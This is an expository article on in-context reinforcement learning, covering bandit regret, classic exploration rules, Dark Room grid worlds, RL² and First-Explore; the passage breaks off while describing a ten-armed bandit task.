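# In-context exploration: how transformer agents search bandits and grid worlds without weight updates

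## Learning a new task without changing the weights: bandits, grid worlds and regret

In-context exploration is trial-and-error search by a neural network whose weights do not change. The network tries actions on an unfamiliar problem and receives rewards. A record of both is added to its input and influences its later actions. This is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. Most of the networks are transformers, which compute each output from a whole sequence of earlier inputs and are also the basis of today's language models. The test problems, slot machines with unknown odds (bandits) and grids with a hidden goal, tend to be small. Researchers can therefore calculate the best possible score and how much an agent lost by having to search.

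### A fixed function of a growing record

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the network's weights after each batch of experience, and whatever the agent has learned sits in those weights. An in-context learner went through training of this kind earlier, on other problems, and then its developers froze the weights. It can still improve on a new problem, because the weights fix a function and not a behaviour. Write θ for the weights, o_t for what the agent observes at step t, and h_t for the record of everything before that. The agent draws its action from a probability distribution:

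a_t ~ π_θ( · | h_t, o_t )

θ stays the same throughout. The record h_t gets longer at every step, and a different record can produce a different action in the same place.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, call a policy of this form an algorithm if the history it reads is long enough to span some learning. For example, the hand-written rule "pull the lever with the highest average payout so far" stays the same between pulls, but its choices change as the averages change. A transformer with suitable weights can compute this rule or a better one. The hard part is finding those weights. RL², from 2016, trains on reward over repeated episodes, while Algorithm Distillation imitates the records of another algorithm's learning.

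In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in-context reinforcement learning as improvement through the context alone. Meta-reinforcement learning is the older, broader term for training an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The common explanation for in-context improvement, which Moeini and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that the network's forward pass, the single computation from input to output, carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm. For the early systems, they mention a more modest explanation, that the network identifies which training tasks the new task resembles and acts as it would there. These explanations are hard to distinguish on familiar tasks.

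### Tasks, episodes and blocks

A task is one fixed environment, such as a bandit with set payout rates or a grid with its goal in a set cell. A task distribution is a collection of tasks with a probability for each. Developers draw the training tasks, and usually the test tasks, from this distribution. A test task unlike those seen in training is called out of distribution.

An episode is one run in a task, from reset to end. A block is a series of episodes in the same task. The context is the record of observations, actions and rewards that the model reads before each action. When an episode ends, the environment resets and returns the agent to its starting position, but the goal stays where it was and the context carries over to the next episode in the block. In the evaluations of Laskin and colleagues, the context starts empty and fills with the agent's own steps. Its length is limited,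 so the oldest steps eventually drop out.

An agent can therefore learn within an episode or across episodes. If it finds the goal of a grid world halfway through an episode and stays there, it has learned within the episode. If it walks straight to the same cell after the reset, it has learned across episodes. For bandits, the distinction is mostly a matter of labeling, because the agent reads the same record whether 500 pulls count as 500 episodes or as one long episode.

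### Cumulative regret

A bandit has K arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed mean, and the agent sees only the reward from the arm it pulls. The agent has to try the arms to find out which is best, but every pull of a poor arm yields less reward on average than the best arm would. It therefore has to balance exploration, acting to gain information, against exploitation, acting on what it already knows to collect reward.

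The usual measure of the cost is cumulative regret, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines against an agent that pulls the best arm every time. In expectation, after T pulls, it is

R_T = Tμ* − E[Σ μ_{a_t}]

Here μ* is the mean payout of the best arm, a_t is the agent's choice at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps. The expectation E averages over the randomness in the payouts and any randomness in the agent's choices. Because the formula uses the arms' means, not their actual payouts, a lucky win on a bad arm does not lower the regret. With two arms whose means are 0.7 and 0.4, R_T is 0.3 times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm.

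Cumulative regret never goes down, so what matters is how fast it grows. Linear growth means that the agent keeps losing a constant amount per pull, while sublinear growth means that the average loss per pull, R_T/T, shrinks towards zero. If T becomes 100 times longer, linear regret becomes 100 times larger, regret of order T^(2/3) becomes about 22 times larger, and regret of order √T becomes 10 times larger, while logarithmic regret increases only by a constant.

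### How a greedy rule gets stuck

The greedy rule pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose arm A returns 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B returns 1 with probability 0.4, and both return 0 otherwise. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, A returns 0 on its first pull and B returns 1, so A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average will drift down towards 0.4 but can never reach 0, because it includes a 1, so the rule never pulls A again. It then loses 0.3 per pull on average, or about 300 over a thousand pulls in which A would have returned about 700.

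More data does not help. Every further pull of B improves an estimate that was never the problem.

The rule can also get stuck on the wrong arm when both arms fail at first, which happens with probability 0.18. If it breaks ties at random, it then picks arms at random until one pays, and stays with that arm for good. B is the first to pay in 4 cases out of 11, which adds another 6.5 percentage points. So at least 18.5% of runs end on the wrong arm, not counting those in which both arms paid at the start. Because a fixed share of runs loses a fixed amount per pull, regret grows linearly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar failure. Its greedy rule starts with an expectation of 0.5 for every arm, while the arms actually pay 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two early successes on the 0.7 arm are enough to keep the rule there, because its estimates for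 the untried arms stay at 0.5.

### Epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Epsilon-greedy keeps the greedy rule from getting stuck by pulling a random arm with probability ε and acting greedily otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and the unlucky start above, half of the random pulls land on A, so A gets about one pull in twenty. Its average climbs towards 0.7, and the rule switches to A. From then on, the other half of the random pulls go to B, which loses an average of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per pull. That is a twentieth of the loss of a stuck greedy run, but regret is still linear because the loss continues at the same rate.

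The remedy is to let ε shrink over time. Slivkins shows that a schedule of roughly t^(−1/3) gives regret of order t^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. With a faster schedule, proportional to 1/t, regret grows only logarithmically. However, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the proof needs a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, which a designer facing an unknown bandit does not have. Epsilon-greedy is also wasteful with many arms, because its random pulls are spread equally over all of them, including those that are almost ruled out by earlier results.

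UCB, for upper confidence bound, directs its exploration by counting. In the version that Slivkins analyses, it tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest score:

score = average payout + √(2 ln T / n)

where n is the number of pulls that arm has had. The second term is a margin of error, chosen so that the true mean very probably lies within it. An arm can score high because it pays well or because the agent hardly knows it.

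In the unlucky start, with T = 1,000, the margin after one pull is 3.72. A scores 0 + 3.72 and B scores 1 + 3.72, so the third pull goes to B. B's margin then drops to 2.63. Even if B returns a reward of 1 again, its score is at most 3.63, so the fourth pull goes to A. One bad draw cannot make the rule abandon an arm, because the other arm's margin shrinks each time the rule pulls it.

The same reasoning limits how often UCB pulls B, and so limits the total regret. Whenever UCB picks B, B's score is at least A's, which is very probably at least 0.7. B's score is also very probably at most 0.4 plus twice B's margin. So twice the margin must be at least 0.3, which can hold only while n is below 8 ln T / 0.3². For a thousand pulls, this gives a loose limit of about 614 pulls of B. For a million pulls, the limit is about 1,228. It only doubles over a horizon a thousand times longer because it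 grows with the logarithm of T, and this is why the regret is called logarithmic.

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, dates from 1933. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible payout rates of each arm, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. When payouts are 0 or 1, it only needs to count each arm's successes S and failures F, as the listing in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows. It then draws each arm's rate from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which is flat before any pull and narrows as the counts grow.

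After the unlucky start, A's distribution is Beta(1, 2) and B's is Beta(2, 1). The draw for A beats the draw for B with probability 1/6, which is A's chance of being pulled next. If A isn't pulled for a long time, B's distribution narrows around 0.4 while A's stays the same. A's chance then rises to about 0.36 per pull, so it should be pulled again soon.

Russo and colleagues use a three-armed bandit to show how Thompson sampling differs from random exploration. Two arms have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one given this record, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 respectively. Epsilon-greedy would make as many random pulls of the second arm, which is almost certainly not the best, as of the uncertain third.

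In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran all four rules as reference points on one bandit with payouts of 0 or 1. They ran each rule 1,000 times, with 500 pulls per run.

| Rule | Regret after 500 pulls | Pulls on the best arm | Runs without a single pull of the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48.5 | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 45.0 | 55.0% | 23.0% |
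| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 74.3% | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 82.4% | 1.1% |

Judging by these figures, each wrong pull added 0.2 to regret, so a run that was wrong throughout had a regret of 100. Nearly half of the greedy runs came close to that, and they account for almost all of the greedy rule's average regret of 48.5. Hardly any run had a regret near that average, which is a reason to report the share of stuck runs next to it. Epsilon-greedy's poor result reflects its setting as much as the rule, because ε must have been small or shrunk quickly for 23% of runs to miss the best arm for 250 pulls.

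Greedy rules can be reasonable over short horizons, where too few pulls may remain to recover the reward lost by exploring. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, keep the greedy rule but add α imaginary successes and β imaginary trials to each arm's record, so that an arm with S successes in N pulls scores (S + α)/(N + β). With α = β = 2, arm A scores 2/3 after its failed first pull. B's score falls towards 0.4 with more pulls, and once it drops below 2/3, the rule returns to A. In their experiments, well-tuned versions matched or beat Thompson sampling.

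The chance of a permanent mistake falls exponentially as the imaginary record grows but never reaches zero, so regret remains linear in the long run. Even so, the regret curves look almost flat over the 5,000 pulls that Zhou and colleagues plot. Likewise, a flat curve for a trained network over a few hundred or a few thousand pulls shows that the agent seldom gets stuck, but does not by itself establish sublinear regret.

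### Average regret and worst-case regret

All of these figures concern a single bandit. One can judge an agent over many tasks by its average regret over a task distribution, which Slivkins calls Bayesian regret, or by a regret bound that holds on every task, including the agent's worst. A worst-case bound also holds for the average, but an agent can meet a bound on average and still exceed it on some tasks.

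If the left arm is better in 95% of a distribution's tasks and the right arm is better in the other 5%, always by 0.3, an agent that always pulls left, whatever its rewards, has an average regret of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per pull. That is no more than epsilon-greedy loses through its random pulls, but in the 5% of tasks where the right arm is better, the agent loses 0.3 on every pull. If the left arm were better in every task, the same agent would have zero average regret without exploring at all. For a network trained on thousands of sampled tasks, low average regret may therefore reflect knowledge of the distribution as much as skill at exploring, and the figure holds only for tasks from that distribution.

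Slivkins proves that for any rule, horizon T and number of arms K, there is a bandit on which regret is at least of order √(KT). The proof uses bandits in which every arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, except for one that does so slightly more often. Detecting an advantage of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls of each arm. If ε is about √(K/T), the agent reaches the horizon at around the time it has enough evidence to identify the better arm. UCB's regret is within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives a bound that shows the same for Thompson sampling.

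This is consistent with the logarithmic growth computed above for UCB, where the gap between the arms stayed at 0.3 as T grew. In the worst case, the gap shrinks as T grows.

### Dark Room

Bandits are hard to explore because rewards are noisy, so one pull gives little information about an arm. In a grid world, a single visit shows whether a cell holds the goal, but there are many cells and reaching them takes time.

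The standard example is Dark Room, a small-scale relative of the Morris water maze, which tests spatial memory in animals. In the version of Laskin and colleagues, the room is a 9 × 9 grid with one invisible goal cell. The agent sees only its own coordinates. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Each episode starts in the centre and lasts 20 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is on the goal cell and 0 otherwise. Any cell can be the goal, so there are 81 tasks. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) trains on 65 of them and tests on the other 16.

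Regret in a grid world is the difference between the rewards collected by an agent given the goal's location and those collected by the agent being tested. If the goal is in a corner, eight steps from the centre, the informed agent arrives on step 8 and stays, collecting a reward on each of steps 8 to 20, or 13 in total. An agent that never finds the goal therefore has a regret of 13 for that episode. Corners are the hardest goals to reach, and averaged over all 81 goals, an informed agent collects about 16.5 rewards an episode.

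An agent can enter at most 20 new cells in a 20-step episode, so it cannot search all 80 cells besides the starting cell in one episode. With perfect planning, four episodes are just enough, because the 80 cells divide into four 4 × 5 blocks arranged like a pinwheel around the centre, and the agent can sweep one block row by row in each episode. In the worst order, the block containing the rewarded corner comes last. The first three episodes then each add 13 to regret, for a total of 39. If the agent reaches the corner on step 16 of the fourth episode and stays there, it collects 5 rewards instead of 13, which adds 8 and brings total regret to 47. From the fifth episode on, the agent walks straight to the corner, so regret stays at 47 however many episodes follow.

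An agent that loses its context at every reset can still recognise the goal when it steps on it and stay there, so it learns within an episode. But it starts each episode without knowing which cells it has already searched or where it found the goal, so its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes. To achieve low regret in this version of Dark Room, an agent needs a record of its failed episodes, in which every reward was 0, and a policy that responds to those zeros by searching elsewhere.

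A second version is also widely used. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the grid has 10 × 10 cells, an episode lasts 100 steps and the test agent starts in a corner. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) also uses a 10 × 10 grid with 100 steps. Because an episode has as many steps as the grid has cells, a careful agent can be sure of finding the goal before the first reset. The best plan, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), is to visit every cell during the first episode. Rewards are also larger than in the smaller room, so raw scores from the two versions are not comparable. An agent that starts in one corner and knows the goal is in the opposite one reaches it in 18 steps and collects 83 rewards, against 13 for the corner goal in the smaller room.

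## Agents trained on reward across repeated episodes

An agent can learn to explore if it is trained on the total reward it collects over a block of episodes, without specifying how it should explore. Two research groups published this idea in November 2016. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its current name. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented almost the same design, developed in parallel.

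### A memory that outlasts the episode

Both groups used recurrent networks, which keep a fixed number of values, the hidden state, and update them at every step. A transformer instead rereads a growing record. In RL², the network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over when an episode ends and the environment resets, and is cleared only when the block ends and a new task begins.

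The slow learning happens between batches of blocks, when a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total discounted reward per block. The fast learning happens in the hidden state within a block. Because the best achievable reward on a task does not depend on the agent, collecting more reward over the block is the same as having less regret, if we ignore discounting. The objective contains no bonus for trying new things.

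Duan and colleagues trained on bandits with payout rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared the agent's total reward with that of hand-written rules. Their greedy rule started each arm with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The Gittins index, which they could only approximate, was the strongest rule overall. It maximises expected discounted reward over an endless run if the designer knows the distribution of payout rates.

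| Pulls, arms | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 5 arms | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² performed about as well as the best rules over 10 and 100 pulls, but worse over 500. The highest of 50 uniformly drawn reward rates averages 50/51, so an agent that knew the best arm would collect about 490 in the last row. RL² therefore had a regret of about 51, nearly twice the Gittins index's 27. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins rule's choices. It then performed as well as the rule, so the network could implement a good algorithm that training on reward had not found.

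The pattern was similar on small random environments with 10 states and 5 actions. RL² collected more reward than every comparison method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best) but less than the best of them over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Duan and colleagues suggest that 10 episodes are too few to learn such an environment properly, and that the trained agent had learned to start exploiting sooner.

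They also trained an agent to find a target in 5 × 5 mazes from images, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes, its successful attempts took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. It did not improve further in episodes beyond the two it had trained for, taking 43 to 44 steps in the third to fifth. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

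Wang and colleagues tested an agent on two-armed bandits over 100 pulls. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB but higher than that of the Gittins index. When they withheld the reward from the network's input, it performed at chance. They also trained agents on bandits whose two payout rates added up to 1, so that pulling either arm gave information about both. These agents beat the agent trained on independent arms when the test bandits had this structure, but did worse than it when the arms were independent. Training thus produces an algorithm fitted to its task distribution. In a maze with a hidden goal, an agent of the same kind took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits.

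Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in much of this work, including DeepMind's AdA, which applied the approach to a far wider range of tasks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains language-model agents to maximise reward across episodes. RL² is now used mainly as a baseline. *METTA* (2026) reports that an agent with a more adaptable memory generalises substantially better than RL² to robot-arm tasks from families absent from training.

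### Why reward alone can produce exploration

Suppose an agent knows that one arm of a two-armed bandit always gives a reward of 0.5. It doesn't know what the other arm gives. With probability 0.4, that arm gives 1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives 0 on every pull. If the agent has a single pull, it should choose the known arm, because the unknown arm's expected reward is 0.4.

With n pulls, the agent can try the unknown arm first and decide afterwards. If the arm pays, the agent stays with it and earns n. If it does not, the agent has lost one pull and earns 0.5 on each of the remaining n − 1. The expected total is

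0.4n + 0.6 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.7n − 0.3

The agent earns 0.5n over n pulls if it never tries the unknown arm. If it tries that arm first, it earns an expected 0.1 less on the first pull and 0.2 more on each later pull, for an expected total of 0.7n − 0.3. Trying the arm is therefore better from n = 2, where the expected total is 1.1 instead of 1.0. Over ten pulls, it is 6.7 instead of 5.

An algorithm that maximises reward over the block will therefore favour the exploratory pull, even without explicit instructions to explore. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an implicit need to explore the task as fast as possible.

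Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only under three conditions. The task has to repeat, since trying the arm loses reward at n = 1. The agent has to remember the result, because without memory it can only mix the two arms blindly, which earns between 0.4 and 0.5 per pull. Later reward also has to count during training. If each episode counts γ times as much as the one before, trying the arm is worthwhile over two pulls only when 0.2γ exceeds 0.1, or γ > 0.5, and at γ = 0 it is not worthwhile for any number of pulls.

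Wang and colleagues built a bandit in which getting information meant giving up more immediate reward. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm was worth 5. The first pull of the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pick from the other ten. But over the five pulls of a block, starting with the eleventh arm gives an expected total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while trying the other ten one after another gives 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then switched directly to the best one.

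For a known task distribution, the policy with the highest expected reward is called Bayes-optimal, and it explores exactly as much as is needed to maximize that reward. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared such policies with trained networks on prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's computation. The paper also showed that the Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of the training, so further training leaves it unchanged. Training may still fail to reach that point, as the 50-armed bandit shows. Until an agent can use what it learns from an exploratory pull, the pull only lowers its reward. First-Explore addresses this difficulty by training a separate policy for exploring.

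### Greedy training on bandits and Frozen Lake

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested the three conditions by removing them one at a time. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small sets of added weights.

The training algorithm was DQN (deep Q-network). The network predicts a value for each action, namely the discounted reward to expect from taking it and choosing well afterwards. Training moves the prediction towards a target:

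target = reward + γ × (highest predicted value at the next step)

γ is an ordinary step discount within an episode and a separate episode discount, 0.9 in the main experiments, at the boundary between two episodes of a block. The target at the end of a block is the reward alone. During testing, the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted value. The training data came from uniformly random play, so the network learned the value of exploratory actions without having to find them itself.

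The bandits had three arms, with one pull per episode. Frozen Lake is a small grid with a start, a goal and holes that end the episode. The agent doesn't see the map and receives a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. After each episode the block ended with probability 1/n, so blocks averaged n episodes. Scores run from 0 for a random agent to 1 for an oracle.

| Mean episodes per block | Bandit: trained agent | Bandit: Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake: trained agent |
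|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

At n = 30, the trained agent's lead over Thompson sampling is larger than the statistical uncertainty. This lead is partly expected, because Thompson sampling is designed for low regret in the long run and explores too much for blocks this short. Duan and colleagues also found a lead over Thompson sampling with ten pulls.

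Rentschler and Roberts take the falling scores as confirmation that exploration needs repetition. For bandits, the result in the last row was almost inevitable, because no policy can beat chance on average with a single pull in an unknown bandit, however well it explores. In the rows between the first and last, a shorter block also leaves the agent less time to benefit from a discovery, so a lower score does not by itself mean that it explored less.

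The context window was the second thing they varied. Its size is in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads.

| Context window (tokens) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The result is clearer in Frozen Lake. Its episodes take many steps, so a 256-token window holds few of them, and the score drops from 0.670 to 0.120. In the bandit, the agent needs very little memory, and performance collapses only at 32 tokens. The bandit score is higher at 256 tokens than at 1,024, though the margins of error just overlap. A shorter window contains less from earlier bandits, which may help. Shortening the window also changed the training, because Rentschler and Roberts kept the number of tokens per batch constant and so used 128 separate records per batch instead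 of 32.

An agent that scores 0.670 can still search poorly. On one 4 × 4 map, Rentschler and Roberts recorded where the agent spent its time over ten trials. An agent that followed the shortest route to the goal, which has five steps, would spend equal time on each cell along the way. In episodes 8 to 30, the agent spent 73% of its steps on the starting cell and the one below it. Some trials never reached the goal, and the worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls. Long failed episodes contribute heavily to this percentage, but they are also the cases in which exploration failed.

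### Exploration with a zero episode discount

The third condition was that later reward must count toward the training target. Rentschler and Roberts set the episode discount to 0, which in a bandit reduces the target to the reward of the current pull. By the reasoning above, this should remove the incentive to explore, but they found no appreciable loss of performance in the bandit. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

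Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network that predicts the average reward of each arm would act greedily. But a transformer's predictions can vary irregularly with the exact contents of a long context. If this variation resembles random draws from the range of plausible rewards, taking the highest prediction amounts to Thompson sampling. In Frozen Lake, the network has to predict rewards many steps ahead, and they suggest its predictions are too inaccurate to serve as such draws.

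The main evidence for exploration is a measurement of how much the agent's actions varied across repeated trials on the same bandit. The actions varied widely at first and became more uniform as results came in. However, each trial began with a different record of random play in the context. A greedy rule applied to these records will also choose different arms at first and converge as the evidence grows, so the measurement can't distinguish exploration from greedy choice.

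The random play raises a second problem. Before every test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the context with randomly chosen actions and their results. If these came from the bandit under test, part of the exploring had already happened before the agent's first choice. For example, the arms in the previous section give a reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. After ten random pulls of each, the worse arm would have the higher average in only about 5% of cases. Even then, a greedy rule would usually recover, because the worse arm's average would tend toward 0.4 with more pulls, and the better arm's average is below 0.4 only about 1% of the time. The paper does not specify whether the random play came from the same bandit. The chance-level score at n = 1 does not show whether it did, because in that condition the bandit changes after every pull.

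Greedy play may also be good enough here. In the results of Duan and colleagues, the greedy rule with five arms beat Thompson sampling over 10 pulls, tied with it over 100, and fell behind only over 500. The blocks of Rentschler and Roberts averaged 30 pulls. A greedy agent that expects 0.5 from an untried arm will also leave an arm that yields less than that, much like the greedy rule with an imaginary record in the previous section. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) describes another way greedy play can lead to exploration, but its result concerns bandits with at least √T arms, where T is the number of pulls. That means at least six arms for 30 pulls, so the result does not cover this case.

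The bandit with the known arm that pays 0.5 would distinguish the two explanations. A zero-discount agent that predicts average rewards should never try the unknown arm, whose average is 0.4, while an agent that does something like Thompson sampling should choose it on the first pull with probability 0.4. Pseudo-Thompson sampling remains a conjecture until someone runs a test like this, ideally with an empty context, and the simpler explanations seem at least as likely.

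The drop in Frozen Lake is easier to understand. Even with a zero episode discount, finding the goal earns reward within the same episode, so the agent still has some incentive to search. But it lacks an incentive to look for a better route once it has found one. If it has found a ten-step route, worth 0.1 per episode, looking for a five-step route risks that 0.1 now for an improvement that comes mostly in later episodes, whose rewards no longer count.

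An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake with targets that stopped at the end of each episode. The agent avoided holes but walked the same loops until it ran out of steps. To make it explore, they had to replace its actions with random ones, every time at first and then less and less often over 20 episodes. One remedy they proposed was to reward actions for what they contribute to future episodes, as a positive episode discount does.

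### Tasks that change midway

In the experiments so far, the task stays the same throughout a block of episodes, and RL² clears its memory when a new block begins. Outside such experiments, the task may change without the agent being told, and its context then contains results that no longer apply.

A long record can make the agent slower to respond when an arm's reward rate changes. Suppose an arm has given a reward on 70 of 100 pulls and its rate then drops from 0.7 to 0.2, while another arm has a settled average of 0.5. A greedy rule that averages over the whole record needs about 67 more pulls before the first arm's average falls below 0.5. With 1,000 earlier pulls at the same rate, it needs about 667. A rule that counts only the last 20 pulls of each arm needs about 9, but its estimates are noisier, so it will choose the worse arm more often when the rates haven't changed.

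How much an agent should forget depends on how often the task changes, and an agent can learn to adjust for this through training. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on bandits whose payout rates jumped often in some blocks and rarely in others. The agent could infer which kind of block it was in only from its rewards. It had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. The learning rate estimated from its behaviour was higher in the blocks with frequent jumps.

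Rentschler and Roberts tried something similar with the Llama 3.1 8B agent. After 30 episodes they changed the Frozen Lake map without notice, moving the holes, start and goal and resizing the grid. Averaged over 50 trials, reward dropped and then recovered to almost its earlier level. The agent was well prepared for this because the map in its training data changed every 20 to 40 episodes. The result shows that a transformer can learn to discount old episodes when its training requires it, for changes much like those it trained on. It is unclear whether the agent received another round of forced random actions after the change, which would have done some of the searching on the new map.

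*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this problem and treats experiments of this kind as useful proof of concept. Run and Ding call a piece of context valid if it improves the agent's decisions in the current task, however old it is. Two of the failures they describe come from context that is no longer valid. An agent may keep imitating behaviour that used to earn a high reward, or a long record of older results may outweigh new results that the agent has already seen. They consider a longer context window an ambiguous improvement because it adds outdated material as well as evidence.

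Run and Ding recommend that individual context windows in training include cases where useful information becomes wrong and the agent earns more by changing its behaviour. Training on many tasks is not enough if each window covers only one. For testing, they propose measuring how much reward an agent loses when stale results are added to an otherwise valid context. They also recommend comparing the full record with one that leaves out everything before the change. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much the old episodes delayed the agent's recovery on Frozen Lake.

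A further test is to bring back an earlier task. An agent that uses only its latest episodes can do well after one change of map, but it has to search from scratch when the first map returns. Rentschler and Roberts changed the map only once per trial, so their experiment cannot distinguish such an agent from one that recognises which episodes still apply.

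## Agents that learn exploring and exploiting separately

An agent trained on total reward has to learn two skills at once, gathering information and using it. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes simple tasks on which such agents, including RL², never learn to explore, however long they train. The paper's method, First-Explore, trains a separate policy for each skill, then combines them.

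### How training on total reward can suppress exploration

The two-armed example from the previous section shows the problem. The known arm always pays 0.5, and the unknown arm pays 1 on every pull with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Trying the unknown arm first earns more over ten pulls (6.7 against 5), but only if the agent acts on what it has seen, which a network with random initial weights can't do. Suppose that on each later pull it uses the result correctly with probability q and otherwise picks an arm at random. Its expected total is then

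0.4 + 9 × (0.45 + 0.25q)

This exceeds 5 only if q is above about 0.24. Early in training q is close to 0, so blocks in which the agent tries the unknown arm earn about 4.45, less than the known arm alone would earn. Training makes higher-reward actions more likely, so the agent chooses the known arm more often. Its records then contain fewer results from the unknown arm, so it has little data for learning to use them, and q stays low. Eventually the agent pulls only the known arm, and further training has no effect.

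Norman and Clune name two conditions for this failure. Exploring must cost immediate reward, and it must pay off only when reliable exploitation follows.

These conditions don't always cause the failure. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, the informative arm also gave less reward than the others, yet a single agent trained on reward learned to pull it first. A likely reason is that no other arm was a safe choice. The agent had to search among the ten ordinary arms, so it could learn to return to a good arm before it learned to use the informative one. The training data also matter. Rentschler and Roberts trained on random play, which keeps sampling every arm regardless of which one the network currently rates highest.

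### Training two policies and choosing when to switch

First-Explore uses one transformer with two output layers, one for the exploring policy and one for the exploiting policy. Within a training block, the policies take turns running episodes, starting with the exploring policy. Only the exploring policy's episodes enter the context, so all the information the exploiting policy has about earlier episodes comes from the exploring policy.

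The network learns by imitating its own better episodes. An exploiting episode qualifies if its return at least equals the best exploiting return so far in the block. An exploring episode qualifies if the exploiting episode right after it exceeds that best return. For example, if the starting baseline is 0 and the exploiting returns are 1, 1 and 3, all three exploiting episodes qualify, but only the first and third exploring episodes do. The reward collected while exploring doesn't affect which episodes qualify, so the network isn't penalized for exploring while it still exploits poorly.

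After training, Norman and Clune test the two policies together on new tasks, using the exploration policy for the first k of n episodes and the exploitation policy for the rest. They try different values of k and keep the one with the highest average total reward. This takes little compute because the weights no longer change.

An earlier method, E-RL² (2018), keeps a single policy and ignores the rewards of the first k episodes during training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the same option for language-model agents that search for information. Norman and Clune object that k must be set before training, and that the algorithm still has to identify which exploring episode made a later success possible.

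### Bandits and Dark Treasure-Rooms

The bandit task has ten arms and lasts 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The mean rewards of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds noise. In a second version, the first arm gives 0, so that trying another arm loses no reward on average.

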